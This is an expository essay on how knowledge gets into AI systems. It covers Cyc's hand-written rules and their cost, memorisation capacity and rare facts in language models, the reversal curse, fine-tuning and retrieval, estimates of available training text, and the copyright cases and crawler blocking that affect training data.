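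Lenat and colleagues planned to start with a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 short articles. At a paragraph per person per day, they expected the work to take about 150 person-years, and they allotted roughly a decade to the project. They also had to enter whatever the articles took for granted. For example, to understand "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened," a reader must know that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. That depends on knowing that news of famous people travels and that people must be alive to hear it. Early articles each required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. The plan excluded perceptual knowledge, such as what a scene looks like.

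By the mid-1990s the project had used about 100 person-years of labour. Lenat (1995), in an article also titled *CYC*, counted roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-made axioms. One axiom is that a person has to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, though half a table isn't a table. Lenat had hoped that the system would soon know enough to learn the rest by reading, but his staff were still writing assertions by hand decades later.

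*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff wrote its rules. They looked through random texts for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows that the head belongs to the horse because barns don't have heads. A staff member would turn this knowledge into a rule, make the rule as general as possible ("animals have heads"), check it against what Cyc already contained, and decide in which contexts it held. Generalising meant that the staff had far fewer rules to write. Stating separately that each of 10,000 kinds of living thing differs from every other kind would take on the order of 100 million rules. The staff instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup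 of the other.

Even so, Cyc took 2,000 person-years, about 13 times the estimate for the encyclopedia. In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu puts the total at 30 million assertions and $200 million, or about $6.70 an assertion. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, each person produced an average of seven or eight assertions an hour.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how fast people wrote knowledge into Cyc. If an assertion has six symbols, each chosen from 100,000 concepts, it contains about 100 bits, and all of Cyc contains about 3 billion bits. Over four million hours of work, that is 0.2 bits per second, or about a sixtieth of the 13 bits per second estimated for speech. The six symbols are an assumption, and the true rate is lower because some symbols are predictable from the others. People presumably spent most of the time deciding what to say and checking it.

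More money wouldn't necessarily have sped up work on Cyc. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp, the company that took over the project, tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of management got longer. This is some of the best evidence that knowledge transfer is a binding constraint, at least when the knowledge has to fit into a single consistent set of rules.

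Cyc did do useful work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, used it to find patients for clinical studies. In another project with the clinic, Cyc searched for chains of cause and effect that might explain statistical links between genetic mutations and disease. One chain connected a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. One of the predicted steps was a raised level of vitamin D, which researchers could check in patients' records.

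Liu argues that the known commercial uses of Cyc relied on ordinary methods that other companies also offered, and finds no evidence that its common sense gave it an advantage. Cyc also never ran on public benchmarks, so outsiders had little to judge it by. Lenat and Marcus concede that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, and that it handled ordinary language less well than the chatbots of 2023.

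By the rough count above, Cyc holds more bits than Landauer thought an adult remembers, but it is nowhere near an adult in ability. One explanation is that it has the wrong bits, since it lacks nearly everything people learn by seeing and doing. Another is that it can't make good use of the bits it has. Stephen Wolfram, who created the Mathematica software, leans towards the second explanation in *Logic, Math and AI*. He thought Cyc had shown that logic alone was too limited a framework.

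### What a statement costs

In *How much is a triple?*, Paulheim (2018) compared the cost of Cyc with that of other knowledge bases, many of which are knowledge graphs that store facts as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". He estimated that each statement cost $5.71 in Cyc and $2.25 in Freebase, a database that volunteers helped to fill. For knowledge graphs that programs had extracted from Wikipedia or other web pages, his estimates ranged from 1 to 15 cents per statement.

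The gap is real but somewhat misleading, because a triple usually records one fact, whereas a rule in Cyc may replace millions of triples, as the rule about biological groups does. The automatic programs also depended on pages that people had already written, and those pages leave out much of the common sense that Cyc's staff wanted to record. But typing in ordinary facts about places, people and films by hand was clearly a poor use of money.

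### The case for hand-built knowledge

Lenat and Marcus argue that the expense buys something language models lack. Their main example is a person who sees his daughter take her first step. Is he smiling? A logic program can work this out from six rules:

- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- People love their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
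- People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The program assumes that he is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. When asked why, it can print the steps and the source of every rule. If the answer is wrong, a person can find the faulty rule and fix it. The chatbots of 2023, by contrast, sometimes cited journal articles that didn't exist. Lenat had an obvious stake in this argument, but tracing an answer back to its premises matters in fields such as medicine.

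Cyc's answers can be inspected but may still be wrong, because nearly all of its rules hold only by default. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of such rules can go wrong. If each step in a hundred-step argument is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the whole chain holds only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Cyc partly compensates by collecting arguments for and against each answer and preferring the more specific ones. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc will conclude that a Spaniard from Vitoria probably speaks Basque.

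Reasoning over so many rules is also slow. Cyc's language can express nearly anything a person can say in English, and no known general method reasons quickly in a language that rich. Cycorp got around this by writing more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, such as one for balancing chemical equations. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but the staff found that more than a million queries in a row had timed out on it. They switched it off about ten years before the paper was published.

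When Cyc was too slow at a new task, Cycorp's staff showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck came back in another form because, after collecting what experts knew, Cycorp also had to collect their shortcuts for using it.

### When language models draft the rules

Language models can produce formal statements with less human labor. Lenat and Marcus describe asking GPT-3 to translate an English question into CycL, Cyc's logical language. The question was whether the person addressed had touched something blue in the French capital on a certain date. The result amazed the Cyc team because it looked nearly right at first. On closer reading, the translation had the date touching the object, nothing stood for the person addressed, and several terms were wrong. Lenat and Marcus thought such drafts might still be useful,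 because Cyc could perhaps repair a garbled translation more easily than translate from scratch.

They proposed using each system to improve the other. A language model would translate sentences into CycL, and Cyc would check whether it could already prove or disprove them. Cyc could also turn its own assertions into English for the model to translate back. Since Cyc already has the correct version, it could mark the model's translations without a person writing the answers.

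GPT-3 is so old that its mistakes are weak evidence about current models. King's 2026 survey describes translation between natural and formal languages as an established use of language models, and reports that AI systems connected to proof software can carry out formally verified deductions. Drafting formal statements is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was for Cyc. How much human work is left depends on what a program can check by itself.

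A program can catch many errors of form. If Cyc has a rule that only physical things can touch something, it can automatically reject a statement that a date is touching something. Formal proofs are even easier to check, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts without anyone having to read the failures. But the checker can't verify that the theorem is the one the mathematician had in mind. If the model leaves out a condition when translating the theorem, it may produce a valid proof of a different theorem.

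Rules about the world are harder to check, since a rule can be well formed and still be false. A model building a knowledge graph might attach a fact about Vitoria in Spain to Vitória in Brazil, and the entry would still be well formed because both are cities. A draft rule for MYCIN might identify the right organism but assign it too high a certainty. A second model or a trusted database can catch some of these errors, but where no reliable record exists, someone who knows the subject has to check.

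Cyc's own figures give a rough idea of what this might cost. Cyc took $200 million and four million hours, which is about $50 an hour and eight minutes per assertion. Suppose a language model drafted all 30 million assertions for almost nothing, and a person spent one minute checking each. The checking would take 500,000 hours and cost $25 million. If one draft in ten was wrong and took the full eight minutes to fix, repairs would add $20 million. The total, nearly all of it for people's time, would be $45 million, less than a quarter of what Cyc cost.

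The assumption that a check takes one minute is the weakest of these. A minute may be more than enough for "animals have heads", but it's far too short for a medical rule that could interact with hundreds of others, and a tired checker may approve a plausible error. Checking only a sample would take less time but leave some errors in place. The method also works only for knowledge that someone can recognise as right or wrong once it is in words, so it misses tacit knowledge.

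## Learning from text

Language models get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote for one another. Nobody has to translate that knowledge into rules, as Cyc's staff did. A model picks up facts, grammar and ways of reasoning as it learns to predict the next token. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts, indicates how much it has learned.

### Loss as bits

A model's loss on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token the writer used. If a model learns where Dante was born, it will give "Florence" a higher probability when it reads "Dante was born in Florence", so its loss on that word will fall.

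| Token | Probability before | Bits before | Probability after | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante | 1/4096 | 12 | 1/4096 | 12 |
| was | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| born | 1/16 | 4 | 1/8 | 3 |
| in | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Florence | 1/256 | 8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | | 27 | | 19 |

The loss falls by eight bits, and seven of those come from "Florence". The other comes from "born", perhaps because the model has been trained on more biographies and gives the word a higher probability. The model is no better at predicting that a sentence will begin with "Dante", since that was the writer's choice.

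File sizes are measured in these same bits. A compression program could use the model's probabilities to store the sentence in about 27 bits before training and 19 afterwards, if the program unpacking it has the same model. In *The Hutter Prize*, an episode of a programming podcast, Bell describes a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The common program gzip shrinks it to 322 megabytes. The record is about 111 megabytes, or 0.886 bits per character, which is within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Shannon published after his guessing experiments. A large language model can shrink the file further, but it can't win, because the rules add the size of the program to the size of the file, and the program would have to include the parameters that store the model's knowledge.

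A fall in loss doesn't show what kind of thing the model learned. It may have memorised the sentence, or it may have learned something general that also helps with sentences it has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that correctly completes "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with a 31-digit number. It could have memorised the digits or worked them out. To separate the two, they compare the model with a reference model that knows the general patterns:

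memorised bits = bits needed using the reference model − bits needed using both models.

If the reference model can already work out the answer, the difference is zero and the answer doesn't count as memorised.

### How many facts fit

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) counted the facts in a model by training it on facts they had made up. They generated up to 20 million people, each with a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Specifying one person's details takes 47.6 bits, and a model could learn them only from the biographies it was trained on. A typical biography had six sentences, such as "She completed her education with a focus on Communications", and the wording and order usually changed each time a person appeared.

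They then trained models of between 1 million and 500 million parameters on these biographies alone, and measured the loss only on the tokens that carried a fact. A model that still needs 7.6 bits to specify someone's details has learned 40 of the 47.6 bits. They added this up over everyone, included what the model had learned about which names exist, and divided the total by the number of parameters to get the model's capacity in bits per parameter.

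After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth, width and network design made little difference. After 100 exposures, the figure was about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the billion bits that Landauer estimated an adult remembers would fit into 500 million parameters, a small size for a language model.

Allen-Zhu and Li also conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. This conclusion is less certain than their experimental results, because it assumes that the 20.5 billion words in those sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits a word. Shannon's estimate of about one bit a letter would give several times as many bits, though many of those reflect the choice of wording rather than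 knowledge.

Real training text is also much less tidy. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much junk text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web page carries the name of its site, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. The models learned on their own which marker went with text worth storing.

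Researchers know roughly where a model stores facts. Part of each layer works like a set of keys and values, according to research summarised in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026). Text about Dante's birth, for example, would match a key, and the matching value would raise the probability of "Florence". When Allen-Zhu and Li removed those parts from their models, the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so the remaining layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, must be able to store facts too. After only 100 exposures, however, the removal reduced the models' capacity by more than a third.

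### Why another experiment found 3.6 bits

Morris and colleagues measured models' capacity to memorise using random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and nothing in one string helped to predict another. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. The amount memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

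The figure of 3.6 includes every bit the model retained about its data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, and varied wordings force it to link each fact to a person instead of to one particular string of words. That link helps the model answer questions. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on a single fixed biography per person could recite it but answered almost no questions about it. The figure of 3.6 is therefore better for estimating how much of its training data a model could reproduce, and 2 or less is better for estimating how many facts people could get out of it.

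Both experiments used small models, but if the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for larger ones, they can memorise very little of each passage on average. Morris and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Its capacity would be about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they had nearly reached capacity, and only then began to get better at predicting text they hadn't seen. One explanation is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to learn what the passages have in common.

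### Facts that few people write about

A model is likely to miss a fact that appears in only a few documents, because it needs many exposures to learn one. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this by searching training sets for documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. People who could read the relevant article did better on the rarer questions than on the common ones, so the rarer questions weren't simply harder. When the researchers deleted the documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model, its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many documents.

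An earlier estimate that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts. They first gave each model the article up to the point where the answer appeared, to see whether it could supply the answer in a familiar setting. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro supplied it for 95–98% of the facts. But when asked ordinary questions, in several wordings and in both directions, these models failed on between a quarter and a third of the facts. When they could write out their reasoning before answering, they failed on 11–12%.

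Most rare facts were stored but were harder to recall than popular ones. The first test showed that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63% of the rare facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. Models, like people, recognise the right context more easily than they recall an answer without cues.

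However, even an unpopular Wikipedia page is fairly prominent compared with most of what people know. Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research field of computer scientists whose papers had 10 to 50 citations. On the hardest seventh of the questions, the best models scored 22–28%, and some of their correct answers were lucky guesses. On the next hardest group, GPT-5 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 67%. These scores understate the knowledge of models that often decline to answer.

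Among 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within measurement error, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li's explanation is that reasoning methods can be compressed, while arbitrary facts can't. Choosing the year a club was founded from about 500 candidates takes nine bits, and no reasoning method can recover the year if those bits are missing. This is a single-author study from a company, but its result fits the capacity experiments.

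*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how rare knowledge gets lost. For example, a few mentions of a fact change the model's parameters only slightly, and training on later text can undo the change. The knowledge that is hardest to collect, such as which supplier delivers late, is usually rare, so pretraining may not pick it up even if somebody writes it down once.

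### The reversal curse

A model can learn a fact in one direction and be unable to use it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, with 30 rewordings of each. Some statements put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". For these, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For statements that put the name first, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one when given the description.

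The training method explains fairly well why a model that learns a fact in one direction may not be able to recall it in the other. Training a model on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" teaches it to predict the title from the name. Because the name comes first, the sentence doesn't train the model to predict the name from the title. A knowledge graph avoids the problem because the same entry can be looked up from either the name or the title.

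The effect seemed to appear with real people too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on. People usually write about Tom Cruise's mother on pages about him, and few pages start with her. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues say in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because so many facts are rare. A rare fact may appear in the training text in only one order.

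Their remedy was to train on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names left intact. Changing what the model has to predict also helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on one reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) finds an advantage for models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. However, in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models trained this way seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately rather than in one representation, and learned the reverse direction only if training had made them predict the name.

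In ordinary use, the problem is now much smaller. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without reasoning, recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order in the article and 74% when it reversed it. Reasoning cut the gap from nine points to two. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder for nearly all of the models. Calderon and colleagues therefore think the models have stored the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it. That may be right, but they couldn't control the models' training text, and many Wikipedia facts probably appear in the reverse order elsewhere. The facts about invented people in the 2023 experiment appeared in only one order, and a fact that a company has written down once, in one order, is more like those.

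### Adding facts by fine-tuning

An organization could fine-tune a model to teach it about products or ward rules, but new facts are hard to add this way. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning teaches models new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with their existing knowledge, and that models become more likely to hallucinate as they learn the new facts. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this as a basic difficulty.

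Newer experiments show the same pattern. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on questions about a mix of facts it knew and facts it didn't, and tested it on other known facts that weren't in the training set. After one or two passes through the data, the model had learned the question format and answered 93% of the test questions correctly. As it went on to learn the new facts, its test score fell by about 15 points. When the researchers trained the model for just as long without the new facts, the score held steady, so the new facts caused the drop.

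One reason may be that fine-tuning on new facts changes how the model processes a question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model pays less attention to the name of the question's subject. A model that gives the name too little weight would tend to give an answer of the right type about the wrong person.

Even when a model memorises a fact, it may be able to do little with it. According to *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), a model that has memorised a new statement about which country Sydney is in may still fail to name the capital of the country Sydney is in. Copying the model's internal representation of the fact from one layer to another often fixed the problem. The paper suggests that fine-tuning stores the fact in a layer where later steps of reasoning can't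 use it. Since the fix worked, the model had evidently learned the fact, and better training methods might store it where those steps can use it.

### Reading at the time of use

A model can also use a text without being trained on it. Its context window is the text it can take into account when producing an answer, and anything in the window affects its predictions without changing its parameters. If the text is too long for the window, or nobody knows in advance which part matters, a search program can find relevant passages in a collection of documents and put them in the window, a method called retrieval.

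Facts in the context window avoid some of the losses in training. One exposure is often enough, whereas training may take hundreds. Berglund and colleagues found that a model could reverse a fact if the statement was in the window. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend much less on how often a fact had appeared in training, as long as the search found the right document. Some dependence remained, perhaps because a model understands a text better when it already knows about the subject. Retrieval also makes facts easy to correct. As *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out, it keeps knowledge outside the parameters, so someone can update a document without retraining the model.

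The window holds much less than the parameters do. A million tokens are about 4 million characters, or roughly 4 million bits at one bit per character. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of facts at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate, 3,500 times as much. Retrieval can draw on a collection of any size, but the retrieved text still has to fit in the window, and the model can overlook a relevant line among thousands of others.

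A model also doesn't retain what it reads this way. Once the text leaves the window, the model has to process it again the next time someone needs it. This may be acceptable when a hospital nurse writes "same as bed four last night", because the model needs last night's notes for one conversation and there is no reason to keep them in its parameters for years. It works less well for expertise that depends on thousands of cases, because a career's worth of patients won't fit in the window and a search program can't be relied on to find the relevant ones.

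### Machine and human reading

Allen-Zhu and Li trained one model on 10 million biographies, showing it each one 1,000 times, in 8.5 days on 64 processors of a type introduced in 2020. If a biography has about 50 words, the training covered 500 billion words, and each processor handled around 11,000 words per second, about 2,700 times as fast as a person reading four words a second.

The person learns far more from each reading, though. At Landauer's two bits per second, someone who spends 12.5 seconds on a biography would remember about 25 of its 47.6 bits. A model that needs 1,000 exposures to learn all 47.6 gains about 0.05 bits per exposure. If the model learned nearly everything, it took in 476 million bits of personal details over the whole run, or 10 bits per second for each processor. This is only five times the human rate, even though the model reads enormously faster.

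The comparison is rough. Landauer's subjects remembered a modest amount of material, and nobody could remember 10 million biographies without mixing them up. Also, by Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, a model with twice as many parameters could store the same facts from 100 exposures, with about a fifth of the computing.

The gap looks wider for language. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an opinion page on a Wellesley College website, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear 105 million words by age four. The real number is probably 10 to 100 times lower. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times the page's figure for the child.

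That ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because children and models end up with different skills. Four-year-olds don't know any contract law, and a model could learn to write simple sentences from a small part of its training text. Children also see and handle the things that people are talking about. Few people would expect these corrections to close a 100,000-fold gap, but the ratio alone doesn't support the page's conclusion that larger language models won't lead to general intelligence. A model that learns inefficiently can still learn whatever people have written about often enough, and how far that gets it depends on how much text there is and how much training methods improve.

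## How much text there is and who may use it

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, made the best-known estimate of how much text is available for training. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the amount of public text people have written with the growth of training sets. In 2024 they revised the estimate and expected language models to be using all of that text between 2026 and 2032.

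### Counting the web

They started with the indexed web, which is the part that search engines can find, and put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. In Common Crawl, a public archive that many training sets draw on, the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about four bytes, so the central values give

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Their median is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It is probably higher than the simple product because the range for the number of pages is lopsided, running from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They also estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion, but that includes all the text search engines can't reach.

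Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues cite one experiment that got its best results after discarding 90% of the raw text. They concluded that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10% and 40% of the web's text without making their models much worse. But a model can train on the same text several times, and they assumed that this repetition could be as useful as having three to five times as much text.

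If a developer keeps 20% of the text and repetition multiplies its value by four, the effective stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4, or about 410 trillion tokens. Both values were chosen for convenience from the middle of their ranges, but the result is close to the paper's figure of roughly 400 trillion. Epoch's online summary by Villalobos and colleagues gives 300 trillion. Either way, only about 100 trillion of these tokens are distinct, and the rest come from training on the same text again.

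### When training sets catch up

The largest training sets of 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, though Llama 3 had 15 trillion, and the sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow 40-fold, from 10 trillion tokens to the stock of 400 trillion, in 4.2 years (log 40 ÷ log 2.4), which is why the median date is 2028. Growth is so fast that if the web held ten times as much usable text, the date would be only 2.6 years later.

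Developers also need enough computing power to process the text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and is most efficient at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the most efficient run of C operations uses about √(20C/6) tokens. Training on 400 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4. Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to the simple trend and to a projection based on computing power, which slows down after about 2030.

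Many developers train a smaller model on more text than this balance suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Training on five times as many tokens per parameter uses about 2.2 (√5) times as much text for the same computing power, and brings the date forward by about a year.

We have now reached the early end of the range, but it's hard to tell how close the largest models are to the limit. If the trend held, the biggest training sets of 2026 would have 60 to 90 trillion tokens, less than the 100 trillion distinct tokens, but developers often keep the real figures secret. OpenAI and Google didn't report them for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Anthropic gave its opponents in a lawsuit a spreadsheet of what its Claude models had trained on, then took it back. Fortune (2025) described the finite supply of human text as a widely accepted issue in the industry, but it cited the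 same Epoch study, so it adds little independent evidence.

### What the count leaves out

Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly another quadrillion tokens, most of them closed to search engines. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using all this text would delay the date by only a year and a half. They doubted that anyone could use it all, because doing so would gravely violate users' privacy, the quality is low, and competing companies each hold a part.

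The estimate has no separate figure for documents inside companies and hospitals, which may contain some of the local knowledge that public text lacks. It also doesn't break the total down by language. People building a model for a language with few web pages could run short of text well before 2028. They could translate text from English, but that wouldn't supply what only speakers of the language know.

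Books that nobody has scanned are missing too. Anthropic estimated that the world has about 130 million unique books (Hershberger, 2026, *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book*). If each has 100,000 words, or 125,000 tokens, they come to about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's training set. Scanning them all would therefore delay when developers run out of text by a few months at most. Developers still want books because they are better written than web text and often contain material that isn't on the web.

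And no count of text includes what nobody wrote down, like the look of a patient that made a nurse go back and check.

### One book's path to a model

Anthropic obtained Charles Graeber's *The Good Nurse*, a true-crime book about a hospital nurse, first from pirate libraries and later by buying it in print. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the company downloaded more than seven million pirated books, including five copies of this one. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey asked some publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, and his team instead bought print copies in bulk, many of them second-hand.

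A contractor then cut off the spines. *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) describes a hydraulic machine that did this and cites a vendor's account that Anthropic wanted to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months. Workers trimmed the pages, fed them through scanners and discarded the paper. A Washington Post report, excerpted in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026), puts the spending at tens of millions of dollars for millions of books, which suggests around $10 per book.

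A scan is a picture of a page, so the files also needed machine-readable text. Character-recognition software compares the shapes on the page with known letters and outputs the most likely matches. It can misread "modern" as "modem", or miss a decimal point and turn a dose of 1.0 mg into 10 mg. If it got 99.9% of characters right, a book with 600,000 characters would still have 600 errors. Those errors would hardly affect how well a model learns English from the book, but they could cause it to learn an incorrect dose.

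The finished file went into a central library with a catalogue of titles and authors. Engineers picked the books they thought would improve a model and tried different selections. They used only a fraction of the scanned books for any one model. If they picked *The Good Nurse*, software would have made a working copy, removed repeated text such as headers and page numbers, and converted the rest into tokens.

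Anthropic could have trained its models without books, but the judge noted that it would have had to spend more on expenses such as staff writers and extra rounds of training. The books cost $10 a copy, and someone else had already paid to have them written and edited.

### What the courts have decided

Graeber and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He called the use "exceedingly transformative", because the model was trained on the books to produce new text and the authors didn't claim that Claude had given users copies of their work. He also allowed Anthropic to scan paper books it had bought, since it destroyed each one and kept only the digital file, but he ruled that fair use did not cover its permanent library of pirated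 books.

The authors argued that the models contained compressed copies of their books, and Alsup assumed this was true for the purposes of his ruling. A model can memorise some books almost word for word, but according to Morris and colleagues' capacity figures, it could store only a tiny part of its training text that way.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the company could in theory have owed more than $70 billion at the legal maximum of $150,000 a book. A judge gave final approval in July 2026. By then, authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). The $3,000 compensates for past piracy, so it is a poor guide to what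 a licence would cost.

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because the writers suing had brought no meaningful evidence of harm to their sales. He warned that companies will generally need to pay. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 case summaries owned by Thomson Reuters. The court noted that the tool couldn't write new text, so the ruling doesn't decide the chatbot cases. OpenAI has asked a New York court to rule that its training was fair use, and that request was still pending in early November, according to the Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

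Courts also disagree about whether lost licence fees count as harm, as Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) describes. The appeals court counted them because it saw a market for training licences developing quickly. Chhabria thought counting them was circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer had a duty to pay one, which is what the court is trying to decide. If other courts follow the appeals court, developers could have to pay for text they now use for free, and a growing licence market would strengthen the owners' case.

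European Union rules allow text mining under certain conditions but let owners opt out. Many old books contain no opt-out notice, and Pala (2026), in *AI firms' mass purchase and destruction of books for model training*, reports a German scholar's view that their status remains uncertain.

### Websites that block crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A site owner can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but the file is only a request. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used archived copies of these files to track rule changes at 14,000 sites whose text appears in three public training sets.

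Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text on sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. On the largest and best-maintained sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and on the news sites among them it reached nearly 45%. These figures overstate the loss to any one company. In one training set, the large sites that blocked OpenAI held 26% of the text, while those that blocked Meta held only 4%. Terms of service restricted about half of all the text, more than robots.txt did, but most crawlers ignore those terms.

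Later studies count websites instead of text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the top million sites and 25.2% of the top thousand fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that just under 60% of the top 500 news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with fewer than 10% of top retailers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that reputable news sites have been systematically adding to their lists of blocked crawlers, and that they block more consistently than misinformation sites do. A developer who respects these blocks can still collect plenty of product pages, but will get less journalism from reputable sites.

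Site owners have an economic reason to block AI crawlers, which send them far fewer readers per page copied than search engines do. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare for mid-2025, when Google's search crawler copied about 14 pages for every visitor it sent, OpenAI's copied 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default that July.

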